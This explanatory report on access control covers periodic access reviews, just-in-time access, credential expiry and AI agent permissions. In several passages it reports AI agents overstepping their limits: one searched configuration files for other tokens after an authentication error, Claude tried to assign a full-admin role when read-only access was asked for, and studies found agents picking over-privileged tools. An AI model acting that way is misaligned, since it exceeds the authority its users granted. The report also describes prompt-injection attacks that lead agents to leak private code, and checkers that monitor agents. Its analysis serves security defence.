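A reviewer could investigate every unclear permission, but she may have dozens of them, and they come back at the next review. Specialists told Kern and colleagues that reviewers often regard the job as "penalty work" and, in the worst case, blindly confirm everything. Repetition may make this worse. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examines programmers who review code written by AI agents. Among those whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points over time, the rate rose for 65%. Some may have had good reason to trust the agents more, but the effort they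 put into comments fitted habituation better.

Exceptional cases give reviewers a reason to leave unusual access alone. Someone covering for a colleague on leave needs permissions that don't match her own job. Employees who change departments often keep doing some of their old work for a while, so companies put off removing their old access. Some of the wrong approvals in the European campaign were apparently just slips by reviewers who pressed the wrong button or decided too quickly.

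Reviewers also have more to fear from revoking needed access than from approving excess access, because only the revocation is likely to bring a complaint. Baumer and colleagues point out that a manager is solely responsible for a wrong revocation but shares the blame for a wrong approval with everyone who approved the same grant in earlier reviews.

A manager who can't tell whether an employee needs a certain grant usually has good reason to approve it. Suppose she believes the experts' estimate that 22.8% of grants are excess. If she revoked such grants blindly, she would remove 3.4 needed ones for every excess one, so revoking makes sense only if leaving an excess grant in place is at least 3.4 times as bad as removing a needed one. If only 5% of grants are excess, it has to be at least 19 times as bad. That may be true for the company, which could suffer a break-in through the leftover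 access, but a wrong approval usually has no consequences for the manager. Telling her to be more careful won't help unless she can also find out more about the grant.

Status-quo bias, the tendency to leave things as they are, may lead people to approve access even when nobody will blame them for removing it. An experiment in which participants had no colleagues to anger gives some idea of how large this effect might be.

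### An experiment with 102 students

Baumer and colleagues asked 102 students in Germany, most of them in business informatics or IT security, to play the head of a marketing department. Each student reviewed the same 160 grants, of which 80 were excess. A short description of the department contained everything they needed to decide correctly, including that graphic designers needed Photoshop and that the trainee had moved from their team to social media.

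The researchers randomly split the students into three groups of 34. One group saw "approve" preselected for every grant, another saw "remove", and the third saw no preselection. All students could choose either answer for any grant. They took 22 minutes on average, or about eight seconds per grant.

Before the review, 50% of the department's grants were excess. Afterwards, excess grants made up an average of 21.6% of those the students had kept. This is not yet a catch rate, but other averages in the study allow us to calculate one. The students revoked 70.3 grants on average and reached a "balanced accuracy" of 91.2%. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the share of needed permissions that employees have, and the share of unneeded permissions that they don't have. In this department there were 80 needed permissions and 312 unneeded ones, and employees held all of the former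 and 80 of the latter at the start. If the average student revoked x excess grants and y needed ones, then

x + y = 70.3 and

½ × [(80 − y)/80 + (232 + x)/312] = 0.912.

The solution is about 61 excess grants and 9 needed ones. The students thus had a catch rate of roughly 76%, and they wrongly revoked between 11% and 12% of the access that employees needed. The same calculation for each group gives these results:

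| Preselected answer | Excess grants revoked, out of 80 | Needed grants revoked, out of 80 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 8 | 26 minutes |
| Approve | 59 | 7 | 19 minutes |
| Remove | 64 | 13 | 21 minutes |

Without a preselection, students wrongly kept 20 grants and wrongly removed 8, so they leaned towards approval. Baumer and colleagues suggest this could be status-quo bias, because the instructions described the grants as existing access that a rejection would take away. If the students already saw approval as the default, that would also explain why preselecting "approve" changed so little. The experiment did not test this explanation directly.

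Preselecting "remove" led students to revoke about ten more grants than the group without a preselection, but just over half of the extra revocations were mistakes. One student in this group rejected everything, which accounts for about two of the five extra mistakes. The three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy.

Baumer and colleagues write that the "remove" group revoked fewer excess grants than the group without a preselection, but the table shows that it revoked more. They based their claim on the average percentage of excess grants among those each student kept, which was 22.9% in the "remove" group and 21.0% in the other. A few students who do very badly can raise this average even if their group as a whole revokes more excess grants.

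Both preselections saved time. Students with a preselection also rated the task as less demanding and less frustrating, but only the "remove" group differed clearly from the group without one.

Software could instead preselect a different answer for each grant. The researchers estimated the effect of perfect advice by combining the "remove" group's decisions on excess grants with the "approve" group's decisions on needed ones. By this estimate, even perfect advice would have led to 64 correct revocations and 7 wrong ones, leaving 16 excess grants in place. But the students had no reason to trust a preselection that was the same for all 160 grants, and reviewers might follow advice more closely if it were usually right. They might then also follow it when it was wrong, as several of the experts in the same study feared.

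Apart from six students who finished in six minutes or less, those who took longer were not more accurate. The six had an average balanced accuracy of 77.1%, compared with the 87.2% they would have scored by approving everything, so they must have revoked a lot of needed access. In such a small group, one student who rejected everything could account for much of the shortfall. Baumer and colleagues suggest asking a second person to check reviews completed suspiciously fast. That seems sensible, but the experiment gives no reason to expect a reviewer who spends 40 minutes to do better than one who spends 20.

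### Why real reviewers do so much worse

The students' catch rate of 76% is about 15 times the rough estimate of 5% for the European campaign.

The students had all the relevant facts, no real colleague lost access, and half the grants on the list were excess, so they kept finding things to remove. Conditions in the European campaign differed on all three points, so the experiment can't show which advantage matters most.

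It does suggest that the number of clicks is not the main obstacle. The average reviewer in the European campaign had 84 grants to check, which would take less than 12 minutes at the students' pace. Some reviewers presumably had far more. But reviewers probably spend most of their time finding out what a permission does and whether the employee still uses it, which the students could skip.

The students' error rate would also be hard for a company to accept. Suppose its average reviewer checks 84 grants, 19 of them excess, as the experts' estimate implies. At the students' rates, she would correctly revoke 15 grants and wrongly revoke 7. If only 4 of the 84 were excess, she would correctly revoke 3 and wrongly revoke 9. Across the whole European campaign, that would mean about 7,800 wrongful revocations every quarter. Reviewers who were merely more willing to revoke would therefore cause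 a great deal of disruption. To catch more excess access without that disruption, a company has to help reviewers distinguish it from access that is needed.

### Clearer screens and plainer names

Jaferian and colleagues designed a new interface, AuthzMap, to give reviewers that help. They had concluded from their interviews that a reviewer has to understand the employee, the job, the access rights and how the access policy has changed over time. They compared AuthzMap with two commercial review systems in a study with 340 participants and seven scenarios.

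AuthzMap made participants more efficient in five of the seven scenarios, more accurate in one and less accurate in another. Jaferian's doctoral thesis, *User-centered design of identity and access management systems*, gives the number of participants as 430 but reports the same gain in efficiency. A better interface can therefore save reviewers time, but these results give little evidence that it prevents mistakes. Saving time is still useful to a company whose reviewers can't finish the list.

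Practitioners strongly support describing permissions in plain language. The ten experts whom Baumer and colleagues interviewed expected plain descriptions to help greatly with lack of knowledge and human error. One specialist told Kern and colleagues that it should be possible to explain what a role contains in one sentence. It is hard to judge a grant without knowing what it allows, so plain descriptions are probably worth providing. But none of these studies compared reviewers who had plain descriptions with reviewers who had technical codes, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

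### Finding doubtful approvals afterwards

A company can also leave the review as it is and search the finished decisions for mistakes. Groll and colleagues developed a method for this and tried it on the European campaign.

Normally only one person decides on each grant, so the researchers could not look for disagreement between reviewers directly. Instead, they trained a statistical model on each reviewer's decisions to find which characteristics of employees and permissions went with approval and which with removal. The model could then predict how that reviewer would have decided on a grant that somebody else had reviewed. For each grant, the researchers counted the predictions from all the other reviewers' models as votes on whether to keep it.

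At first, the models voted to keep almost everything, because nearly all the decisions they were trained on were approvals and many of the models were voting on unfamiliar cases. For example, a model trained on a marketing manager's decisions had no basis for judging a software developer's access to a different application, so it tended to vote "keep".

The researchers solved this by giving more weight to models of reviewers who had decided on many similar grants. Suppose two models with weights of 0.9 and 0.8 vote to remove a grant and a third, with a weight of 0.3, votes to keep it. The vote to keep it then has 0.3 of the total weight of 2.0, or 15%. In the final test, the software flagged an approval if this share was below 60%.

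Experts from the two companies confirmed 30 of the software's 33 flags, but the software had searched 34,744 approvals and may have missed most of the errors. If only 1% of the approvals were wrong, it found fewer than a tenth of the 347 mistakes. A less strict setting would have flagged more approvals, though Groll and colleagues expect that a smaller share of the flags would have been correct. The experts also examined the approvals because the software had flagged them, which may have influenced their judgement.

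A more basic limitation is that the method depends on other reviewers having removed similar access. If everyone approves a permission because nobody understands its name, every model will learn to approve it too. The software can therefore find decisions that differ from those of other reviewers, but not mistakes that all reviewers make.

Even a few flags can be useful if someone investigates the cause. The flagged decisions included the four approvals for employees who had left, which showed that administrators didn't always hear about departures. Fixing that would prevent similar mistakes in later reviews.

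An easier way to find poor reviews is to ask reviewers to rate their own performance. In the student experiment, these ratings matched actual accuracy fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6. Baumer and colleagues propose using such ratings to estimate quality in real reviews, where nobody knows the right answers. However, a manager who has just signed off on her department's access for the auditors has something to lose by admitting that she did it badly, which the students did not.

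### Smaller batches, riskier grants and usage data

Other proposals have even less evidence behind them. In *Contributions to Data Quality in IAM*, Kern (2026) writes that he knows of no research outside his own dissertation on how to tell whether review decisions are correct. The dissertation includes both the student experiment and the method for flagging approvals.

*Optimizing Access Certifications* (Gupta, 2025) recommends dividing large reviews into smaller segments and giving them to more people. The students who took longest tended to find the task more frustrating, but they were no less accurate. All the students reviewed 160 grants, so the experiment did not test batch size.

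Grouping grants by meaning is more promising than making the batches smaller. The experts suggested, for instance, grouping all of a departing employee's permissions so that a reviewer can reject them all at once. If the European company had sent such a group to the manager, the uninformed administrator would not have had to decide on part of it. Nobody appears to have measured how many mistakes this would prevent in general.

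Gupta also recommends concentrating on high-risk permissions. *Rethinking User Access Certifications*, an article from the IT auditors' association ISACA, advises companies to consider how they grant access. Reviews are more likely to be worthwhile where administrators grant and remove access by hand, and may not justify their cost where software does it. Gupta suggests that companies with automated access can review the rules the software follows instead of every resulting grant.

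Neither source includes measurements. The argument for selecting by risk is mainly arithmetical, as in the earlier example of administrator grants. Reviewers might also take more care over a shorter list, but that is a guess. One expert believed that reviewers want to be diligent and would review the highlighted grants carefully if they could pass over the rest quickly. Another warned that this depends on the quality of the highlighting, since reviewers will look less closely at grants the software doesn't highlight.

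Usage data would address reviewers' lack of knowledge more directly. Gupta proposes showing reviewers when an employee last used a permission and whether colleagues in similar jobs have it. Baumer and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Puchta and others that found benefits from adding outside data to access reviews.

But reviewers may learn less than they expect from a record of the past 90 days. Oso found that workers used only 4% of their permissions in that time, while the experts believed that 22.8% of grants are excess. If both figures held for the same company, and for permissions and grants alike, at most 24% of the unused access would be excess, hardly more than the 22.8% for all access. Learning that nobody had used a permission for 90 days would therefore barely help a reviewer judge whether it was excess. This is only a rough check, because the experts may have guessed too low and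 the two figures count different things. Still, it suggests that recent usage data are more useful for deciding which grants to keep than which to revoke. A longer record would help more, because it would include yearly tasks.

Some companies try to make approval harder instead, which might mean requiring a written reason before a reviewer can keep a high-risk permission. The experts expected this to make reviewers think more, but also to annoy them. One expert had worked at a company that required a note for each permission under review, and a reviewer there got past the check by typing question marks into every field.

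## Does just-in-time access stop privileges from building up?

Periodic reviews fail mainly because access stays in place until someone decides to remove it. With just-in-time access, a permission ends unless its holder asks for it again, so the permissions that people and agents hold at any moment stop accumulating. But the right to request permissions can accumulate instead, and so can rules that approve requests automatically.

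### One request from start to finish

Suppose the accounts clerk, now in sales, needs to approve invoices for one afternoon. An administrator must already have made her eligible, which means she may request this permission but doesn't yet have it.

She requests the permission, stating why she needs it and for how long. Software checks the request against the company's policy and may approve it if the risk is low, or pass a riskier one, such as a request from an unfamiliar device, to her manager. After approval, the system either adds the permission to her account or creates a temporary account for the job. She approves the invoices, and the system automatically withdraws the permission when the time runs out. A log records who asked for access, who approved it, how long it lasted and what she did with it.

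The Cloud Security Alliance's *Killing Standing Privileges* (2025) recommends grants of 30 to 60 minutes for routine administrative changes and a few hours for maintenance work. If 200 administrators each make one request a day and each grant lasts an hour, then by Little's law an average of 200 × 1/24, or about eight, grants are active at any moment, compared with 200 if every administrator had standing access. That average stays at eight however many years the company runs the system. If each task takes only 15 minutes, about six of the eight grants are no longer needed, but each of those expires within 45 minutes.

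### How an agent asks for its first access

An agent with no credentials can't prove who it is, so it can't request any. Surapani and colleagues call this the bootstrap paradox and resolve it by separating an agent's identity from its authority to act. When a company starts an agent on its own servers, the platform can give it a credential that proves only that it is, say, the complaints agent. The agent presents this credential to the access service, which checks whom the agent is working for, what action it is requesting and whether policy permits it. If policy permits the action, the service issues a second credential for that action only.

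The identity credential has to work for as long as the agent may need to make requests, so some standing access remains. If the service granted every request that came with this credential, anyone who stole it could get all the access the agent could request. The check on each request therefore matters more than how soon the resulting credentials expire. That check is also hard to do well because, as Surapani and colleagues point out, there is no widely adopted way to describe an approved task so that an email server or database can check whether a request serves it.

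An agent on someone's own computer poses a harder problem, because no company platform vouches for it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and three similar ones. Such agents need their users' account credentials and access to local files. In all four, the code that controlled file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text, so an attacker who took over the agent with a malicious message might also get past the file controls.

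Just-in-time access also fails if the agent can find other credentials. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes an agent that hit an authentication error partway through a task and searched configuration files for other access tokens instead of asking for permission. A company that introduces just-in-time access therefore also has to remove the old standing credentials.

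### Why people approve almost every request

Human approval adds protection only if the approver sometimes says no. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Each prompt covers one action rather than a period of access, but the user faces much the same choice as a manager handling just-in-time requests.

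A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of them. Users turn down 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans than to commands, but a plan is also easier to disagree with than a routine command.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

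Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automatic checker, a language model that decides whether an action is safe and within the user's instructions. The checker blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Humans stopped only six commands that the checker allowed, so using both would have blocked 943. The testers had none of their own code at risk, which may have made them less careful than real users, and Anthropic was promoting the checker. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real cases where Claude Code had overstepped its instructions, the checker missed 17%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

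Companies can ask for approval once per task instead of once per command. Approvers then see fewer prompts and may take more care over each. However, a manager who grants an agent 30 minutes of write access doesn't know which files it will change, so she may be less likely to spot a dangerous action.

### How eligibility and approvals become standing access

When permission prompts become tiresome, people stop them with a permanent rule. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had created a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking. For 5% of users, the rule covered every command. Another 43% had allowed general-purpose programs such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can. The share of users with such rules was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started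 with all permission prompts switched off.

These rules accumulate because an annoyed user has an immediate reason to add one and hardly ever a reason to delete one. Anthropic's checker now ignores the broadest rules while it is running, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

Eligibility can build up too. If the clerk moves to another department, she may remain on the list of people who can request invoice approval. She won't notice, because she no longer makes such requests. Unneeded eligibility therefore stays until someone finds it in a review, and it builds up by the same formula as excess access.

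The danger of unneeded eligibility depends on how requests are approved. If software approves them automatically, someone who steals the clerk's account can get the invoice permission within seconds. The main difference from standing access is then that the request is logged, and an unusual request may alert the security team. If a manager has to approve requests, the thief also has to get past the manager, but a manager who has approved dozens of genuine requests that week may not check this one closely. Companies can limit the problem by giving eligibility an end date, as they do with the access itself.

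### Exceptions and workarounds

In a hospital, wrongly refusing access can harm a patient, so many record systems let staff override the normal rules. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of one hospital that relied heavily on such overrides. Staff used them so often and so widely that Rostad and Edsberg no longer considered them exceptions.

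This doesn't mean that the staff were snooping, because doctors and nurses have to override the normal rules when those rules don't fit the work. But routine overrides make it harder to find the improper ones. A simulation in *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, found that a large hospital could not feasibly audit all its overrides, and that checking even a few percent would take a lot of work. Just-in-time systems usually need an emergency route too, and a company that finds people using it every day should probably change the normal rules.

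Few companies have got far enough with just-in-time access to face these problems. CyberArk, which sells software for managing privileged access, surveyed 500 US specialists and found that only 1% had fully implemented a modern just-in-time model. CyberArk has an interest in a low figure, and "fully implemented" is a demanding standard. But 91% also said that at least half of their privileged access was always on, so even partial adoption seems limited. Security MEA's *Only 1% of Organizations Have Adopted Just-in-Time Privileged Access* reports that 63% of those surveyed admitted that employees bypass controls to move faster, which may help explain the limited adoption. Employees will have more reason to bypass a just-in-time system if it takes an hour to answer a request.

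### Working out permissions from the task

AI agents could avoid many access requests if software worked out the necessary permissions before each task began. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* tested this with 600 office tasks from six departments of a fictional company. Each task came with a list of the permissions it required, from a set of 15. The researcher trained a small language model on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100.

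The evaluation scored each permission by risk, from 1 point for the least dangerous to 3 for the most dangerous. An agent with all 15 permissions had 31 points. Limiting the agent to permissions its department might need cut this by 28%, to about 22 points. When the small model also selected permissions for each task, the average fell to less than 5 points, 84% below the original 31. About 4.3 of those points were for permissions the task needed and about 0.5 were surplus, whereas the surplus had been as high as 18 points with department limits alone.

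However, 23% of tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. A more generous setting reduces such failures but leaves more surplus access. The next table shows this trade-off, without the department limits, for the small model and for Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model.

| Model and setting | Tasks missing a needed permission | Average surplus per task, in risk points |
|---|---|---|
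| Small model, strictest | 27% | 0.42 |
| Small model, recommended | 21% | 0.53 |
| Small model, most generous | 16% | 0.97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, strictest | 22% | 0.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, standard | 11% | 1.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, most generous | 10% | 2.88 |

Before the test, the researcher decided that a usable system should fail fewer than 10% of tasks in this way and average at least 90% precision, the share of granted permissions that are needed. No setting met both conditions.

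Granting too few permissions is safer than granting too many, but it creates work for people. If a company's agents carry out 1,000 tasks a day and 23% of those tasks need an extra permission, someone has to deal with 230 requests, or about one every two minutes of an eight-hour day. At that rate, the approver may fall into the same habit as Claude Code's users. The company could let software approve extra read permissions and have people review only the more dangerous requests, though reading confidential data can be dangerous too.

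Excess access can come from overly broad permissions as well as from the model's mistakes. Permission to read databases accounted for a third of the risk-weighted surplus. It covered both harmless and sensitive data, so the model couldn't grant access to one without the other. Splitting this permission would probably help more than using a better model.

The case for per-task access is still strong. A small model can probably select an agent's permissions in less than a second, and even an imperfect selection removed most of the unneeded permissions that department limits left. However, the test tasks were synthetic, came from the same departments as the training tasks and included no attacks. An attacker who can alter a task's description may be able to obtain any permission the department allows. No model can foresee every permission a task will need from its description, because an agent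 may discover halfway through that a repair requires access to another system.

### Agents that use more power than they need

An agent that can ask for more access may ask for too much. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automatic checker stopped it. A time limit would have shortened this access without making it any less powerful.

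In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents make this kind of choice. They wrote 544 scenarios, each with a task and six simulated tools, any of which could complete it. Three tools were ordinary and three had more power than the task needed. To change an employee's manager, for example, an agent could use the normal personnel system or write directly to the database and skip the usual checks. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

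Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 65% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, but below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The problem got worse when ordinary tools failed. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in five scenarios, but switched to a powerful tool in 13 scenarios after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. It reduced the rate from 69% to 63% in one model and raised it from 50% to 61% in another. Training aimed at this problem worked better and lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 27%.

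Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tried a cheaper remedy on eight models. They added a label to each tool that gave its type of access and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. In other runs they told the model to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry before using a stronger one. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large model, show why it matters what one counts:

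| What the model received | Used a powerful tool too early | Used one at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Labels alone halved early switches to a powerful tool, but mostly because the model tried the other ordinary tools before switching. It didn't need to switch, since every ordinary tool worked on the second attempt. Even with labels and the instruction, it used a powerful tool unnecessarily in 39% of scenarios.

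Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool too early, but without labels or the instruction it completed only 20% of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. This is safe, but a user who wants the task finished may respond by giving the agent more access.

Both studies used simulated tools, and neither tested newer models such as Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which may choose better. But a company doesn't have to rely on the model's choice. If an agent never needs to write directly to the personnel database, the company can leave that permission off the list of those the agent may request.

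### A proposal to charge agents for access

The permission leases that Parkinson and colleagues propose are part of a larger design called elastic least privilege, which they describe as an untested concept. An agent starts each task with a small set of permissions, its baseline. It can request more within an envelope its owner set in advance. A ceiling forbids certain actions and combinations whatever the reason. Each extra permission uses up units from a budget that refills over time. The agent can see how many units each permission uses and can return permissions early to save units. If a lease ends or the budget runs out, the agent automatically goes back to its baseline.

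The price per minute depends on how powerful the permissions are and how close the agent is to a forbidden combination. The main forbidden combination has three parts: text from strangers, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change things. An agent with all three could follow a stranger's instruction to publish secrets. If k is the number of parts the agent has had since the session began, the price is

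1/(1 − k/3) × the total weight of its extra permissions,

with a weight of 1 for reading and 3 for writing. The multiplier is 1.5 for one part and 3 for two, and the system refuses any request that would add the last part.

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a public code repository. It can already read comments by strangers, so k is 1, and reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository lets it send information out, so k rises to 2, and reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. If the agent reads for six minutes to find the bug, then reads and writes for another six to fix it, it uses 9 + 72 = 81 units, or 93 with a surcharge for repeated requests. Requesting both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240. An agent that tries to save units therefore holds less access for less time.

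Parkinson and colleagues also simulate the GitHub attack, in which planted text tells an agent to publish its user's private code. The agent requests access to one private repository after another, and the price rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. After eight repositories, its budget can't cover a ninth, and the system sends the owner a single request that covers the ninth and all later ones. About ten minutes later the budget runs out and the agent loses access to all eight. It never gets permission to publish, even after losing access to the private code, because the system still counts the sensitive data it has read.

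The ceiling provides most of the protection in this example. The budget limits how many repositories the agent can read, but the agent could copy the code in those eight within seconds. The researchers chose the prices and the agent's behaviour themselves, so the simulation illustrates the design without showing that it works. The design also depends on every route to the data passing through the system and on correct labels for every tool. If someone labelled a tool with an outside connection as having none, the ceiling wouldn't prevent a leak. A hijacked agent could also use up the budget on purpose and block legitimate work.

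Some legitimate tasks, such as moving code from a private repository to a public one, require the forbidden combination. The owner then has to approve an exception. If such tasks are common, exceptions may become as routine as they did in the hospital logs.

An agent's baseline permissions can also grow. If the agent keeps requesting the same permission, the system suggests that the owner make it permanent. It also suggests removing baseline permissions the agent no longer uses. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a series of reasonable additions could still give the agent too much access. An owner who is tired of requests has good reason to accept additions, but little reason to accept removals that might bring the requests back.

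## When do expiring and narrowly scoped credentials end access?

An end date on a credential ends access only if replacing the credential requires a new decision to grant access. In many systems, software issues the replacement automatically, and access continues for as long as the software runs. Narrow scope instead limits what a holder, or a thief, can do while the credential is valid.

### Keys, tokens and certificates

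Suppose a company wants its complaints agent to read the support mailbox. The simplest method is a static key, a long random string that an administrator creates once and pastes into the agent's configuration file. Anyone who copies that file can also read the mailbox, possibly for years.

Most large online services also offer OAuth, a standard way to give one application access to another. The administrator logs in to the mail service and clicks "allow", and the service gives the agent two tokens. The access token opens the mailbox and typically expires after about an hour. The refresh token, which can't open the mailbox itself, lets the agent get a new access token each time the old one expires. It may last for months, or until somebody revokes it.

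This arrangement limits the damage from a leaked access token. The agent sends that token with every request, so it is more likely to leak than the refresh token, but a thief who gets only the access token can use it for an hour at most. However, the long-lived refresh token gives the agent standing access. After a single click, the agent can go through 8,760 one-hour tokens in a year and read the mailbox the whole time, whether or not it has complaints to answer. An auditor who listed the company's access tokens would not see this, because none would be more than an hour old.

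Some services also limit how long refresh tokens last. A limit on idle time cuts off an agent that has stopped running, but not one that keeps checking a mailbox nobody needs it to read. A fixed limit of, say, 90 days cuts off both, and somebody then has to click "allow" again to restore access.

A certificate is a digital document in which an authority vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to a named holder, such as a website or a program. The holder can prove that it has the matching secret key without sending it. Certificates expire, but they usually establish only who the holder is. The system receiving the certificate decides what the holder may do, so an expired certificate can lock a program out without changing its permissions.

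Issuers use a signing key to mark certificates and many tokens as genuine, and anyone who has the key can make new ones. To find out how long access can last, a company therefore has to check what can produce new credentials as well as when the current one expires.

### Expiry, rotation and a new decision

Expiry, rotation and a renewed check of need are different, though people often talk about them as if they were the same. Rotation replaces a credential with a new one that gives the same access. A renewed check of need determines, by a person's judgment or a rule, whether the holder should still have the access.

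| Event | Effect on a stolen copy | Effect on access the holder no longer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The copy stops working | Access ends unless the holder gets a new credential |
| Rotation | The copy stops working once someone cancels the old credential | None |
| Check of need | None, unless the check leads to revocation | Access ends if the check finds that it is unneeded |

If the company rotates the accounts clerk's credentials every month, it will have issued her 24 new ones by two years after she leaves accounts, each of which let her approve invoices. Rotation protects her account against thieves but removes none of her excess access. In the renewal formula, automatic rotation makes r, the chance that an unneeded credential is renewed, close to 1.

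Expiry is a rough check on whether someone still needs access, but only if renewal takes some effort. A clerk who has stopped using a system probably won't fill in a form to keep her access to it.

When software renews tokens automatically, a valid token is poor evidence that anyone still wants its holder to have access. Surapani and colleagues note that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request.

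### What narrow scope adds

A credential's scope consists of the actions it allows and the resources it covers. In the earlier GitHub example, the coding assistant needed only two tools in a single repository, but its token allowed about 40 tools. If the user could reach 50 repositories, the token allowed up to 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, when the task needed only two. If the token had expired after an hour, all 2,000 would still have been available during that hour.

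Companies rarely have to invent the categories for narrow tokens. Parkinson and colleagues point out that GitHub already sorts repository roles into five levels, from Read to Admin, and that Amazon's cloud service, AWS, classifies every action as List, Read, Tagging, Write or Permissions management. These labels describe what an action can change, not how sensitive the data is. "Read" covers both a public notice and a patient's file, so a company also has to limit which resources each token can reach.

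Hiding tools from an agent doesn't narrow its credential. An agent usually reaches GitHub through a tool server, a program that holds the token and carries out the agent's requests. If the company shows the agent only two of the 40 tools, the server's token still works for all of them. For this reason, Parkinson and colleagues treat tool servers as potentially hostile. Limiting the token itself is safer because GitHub enforces that limit.

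Even then, the limit works only if the system that receives the token checks it properly, which Microsoft's email service failed to do in 2023.

### A Microsoft key that outlived its retirement date

In May and June 2023, hackers with suspected ties to the Chinese government got into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They used a Microsoft signing key from 2016 to forge access tokens. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, explains why the key still worked in 2023.

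Microsoft had intended to retire the key in March 2021, but nothing made it stop working when that date passed. The company had automated key rotation in its sign-in system for businesses, but staff still rotated the keys for consumer accounts by hand, and not often. After a major cloud outage linked to this manual process in 2021, Microsoft stopped rotating the consumer keys. It also had no automatic alert about the age of active keys.

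The key should have opened only consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft's software checked tokens let it open business and government accounts too. The panel concluded that without that flaw, the hackers would not have reached the State Department, the Commerce Department or any other business customer.

The panel also concluded that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept rotating its keys. That seems right, but rotation might not have prevented the break-in. When the panel finished its work, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. If they could get back into the place they took it from, they could have stolen its replacement. The panel recommends rotating keys automatically, for example every month, and using separate keys for separate customers, so that a stolen key gives less access.

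### Four credentials out of thousands

In October 2023, hackers broke into Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, and obtained credentials belonging to its customer Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network. Cloudflare set out to rotate all the leaked credentials, of which there were thousands, but missed one token and three service accounts. It missed them because it mistakenly believed they were unused, according to *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas.

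But if nobody uses a credential, that is a reason to cancel it. If Cloudflare had been right that the four credentials were unused, cancelling them would have disrupted nothing. Because it was wrong, something would have stopped working, and staff would have discovered the mistake.

The intruders first tried the stolen credentials on 14 November, four weeks after the theft. They got into Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug database, and later downloaded 76 code repositories to a server they had compromised. If the credentials had lasted only a week and the intruders had no way to renew them, all four would have expired before 14 November, even though Cloudflare had overlooked them.

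Cancelling a stolen credential doesn't undo what the thief has already done with it. On 16 November, the intruders used one of the service accounts to create a new user account that looked like an ordinary employee's. This would have let them keep their access if Cloudflare had closed the service account. A week later they added the service account to an administrator group, which set off an alert. Cloudflare closed the service account 35 minutes after the alert, but took another 48 minutes to find and close the account the intruders had created.

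Cloudflare then rotated all its production credentials, more than 5,000 of them, in a clean-up that occupied much of its technical staff until early January.

### Leaked keys that still work years later

Cloudflare knew that its credentials had leaked, but many owners of leaked credentials either don't know or don't act. The security company GitGuardian searches public code on GitHub for "secrets", its term for passwords, keys and tokens that programmers have left in their files. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.6 million new secrets in 2025, up 34% in a year. The company also retested secrets that had worked when it first found them. *Secrets Sprawl Statistics 2026* (Cankurt, 2026) dates the retest to January 2026.

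| Year GitGuardian found the secret | Share still valid |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

Owners who cancel a leaked secret seem to do so early. Almost a quarter of the secrets from 2025 had already stopped working, but the share of 2022 secrets that still work is only 13 percentage points lower after three more years. Help Net Security's *70% of leaked secrets remain active two years later* reports that 70% of the 2022 secrets still worked in GitGuardian's previous report. If both tests used the same method, about 9% of those working secrets were cancelled or expired over the following year. At that rate, half of the 2022 secrets that work today would still work almost eight years from now.

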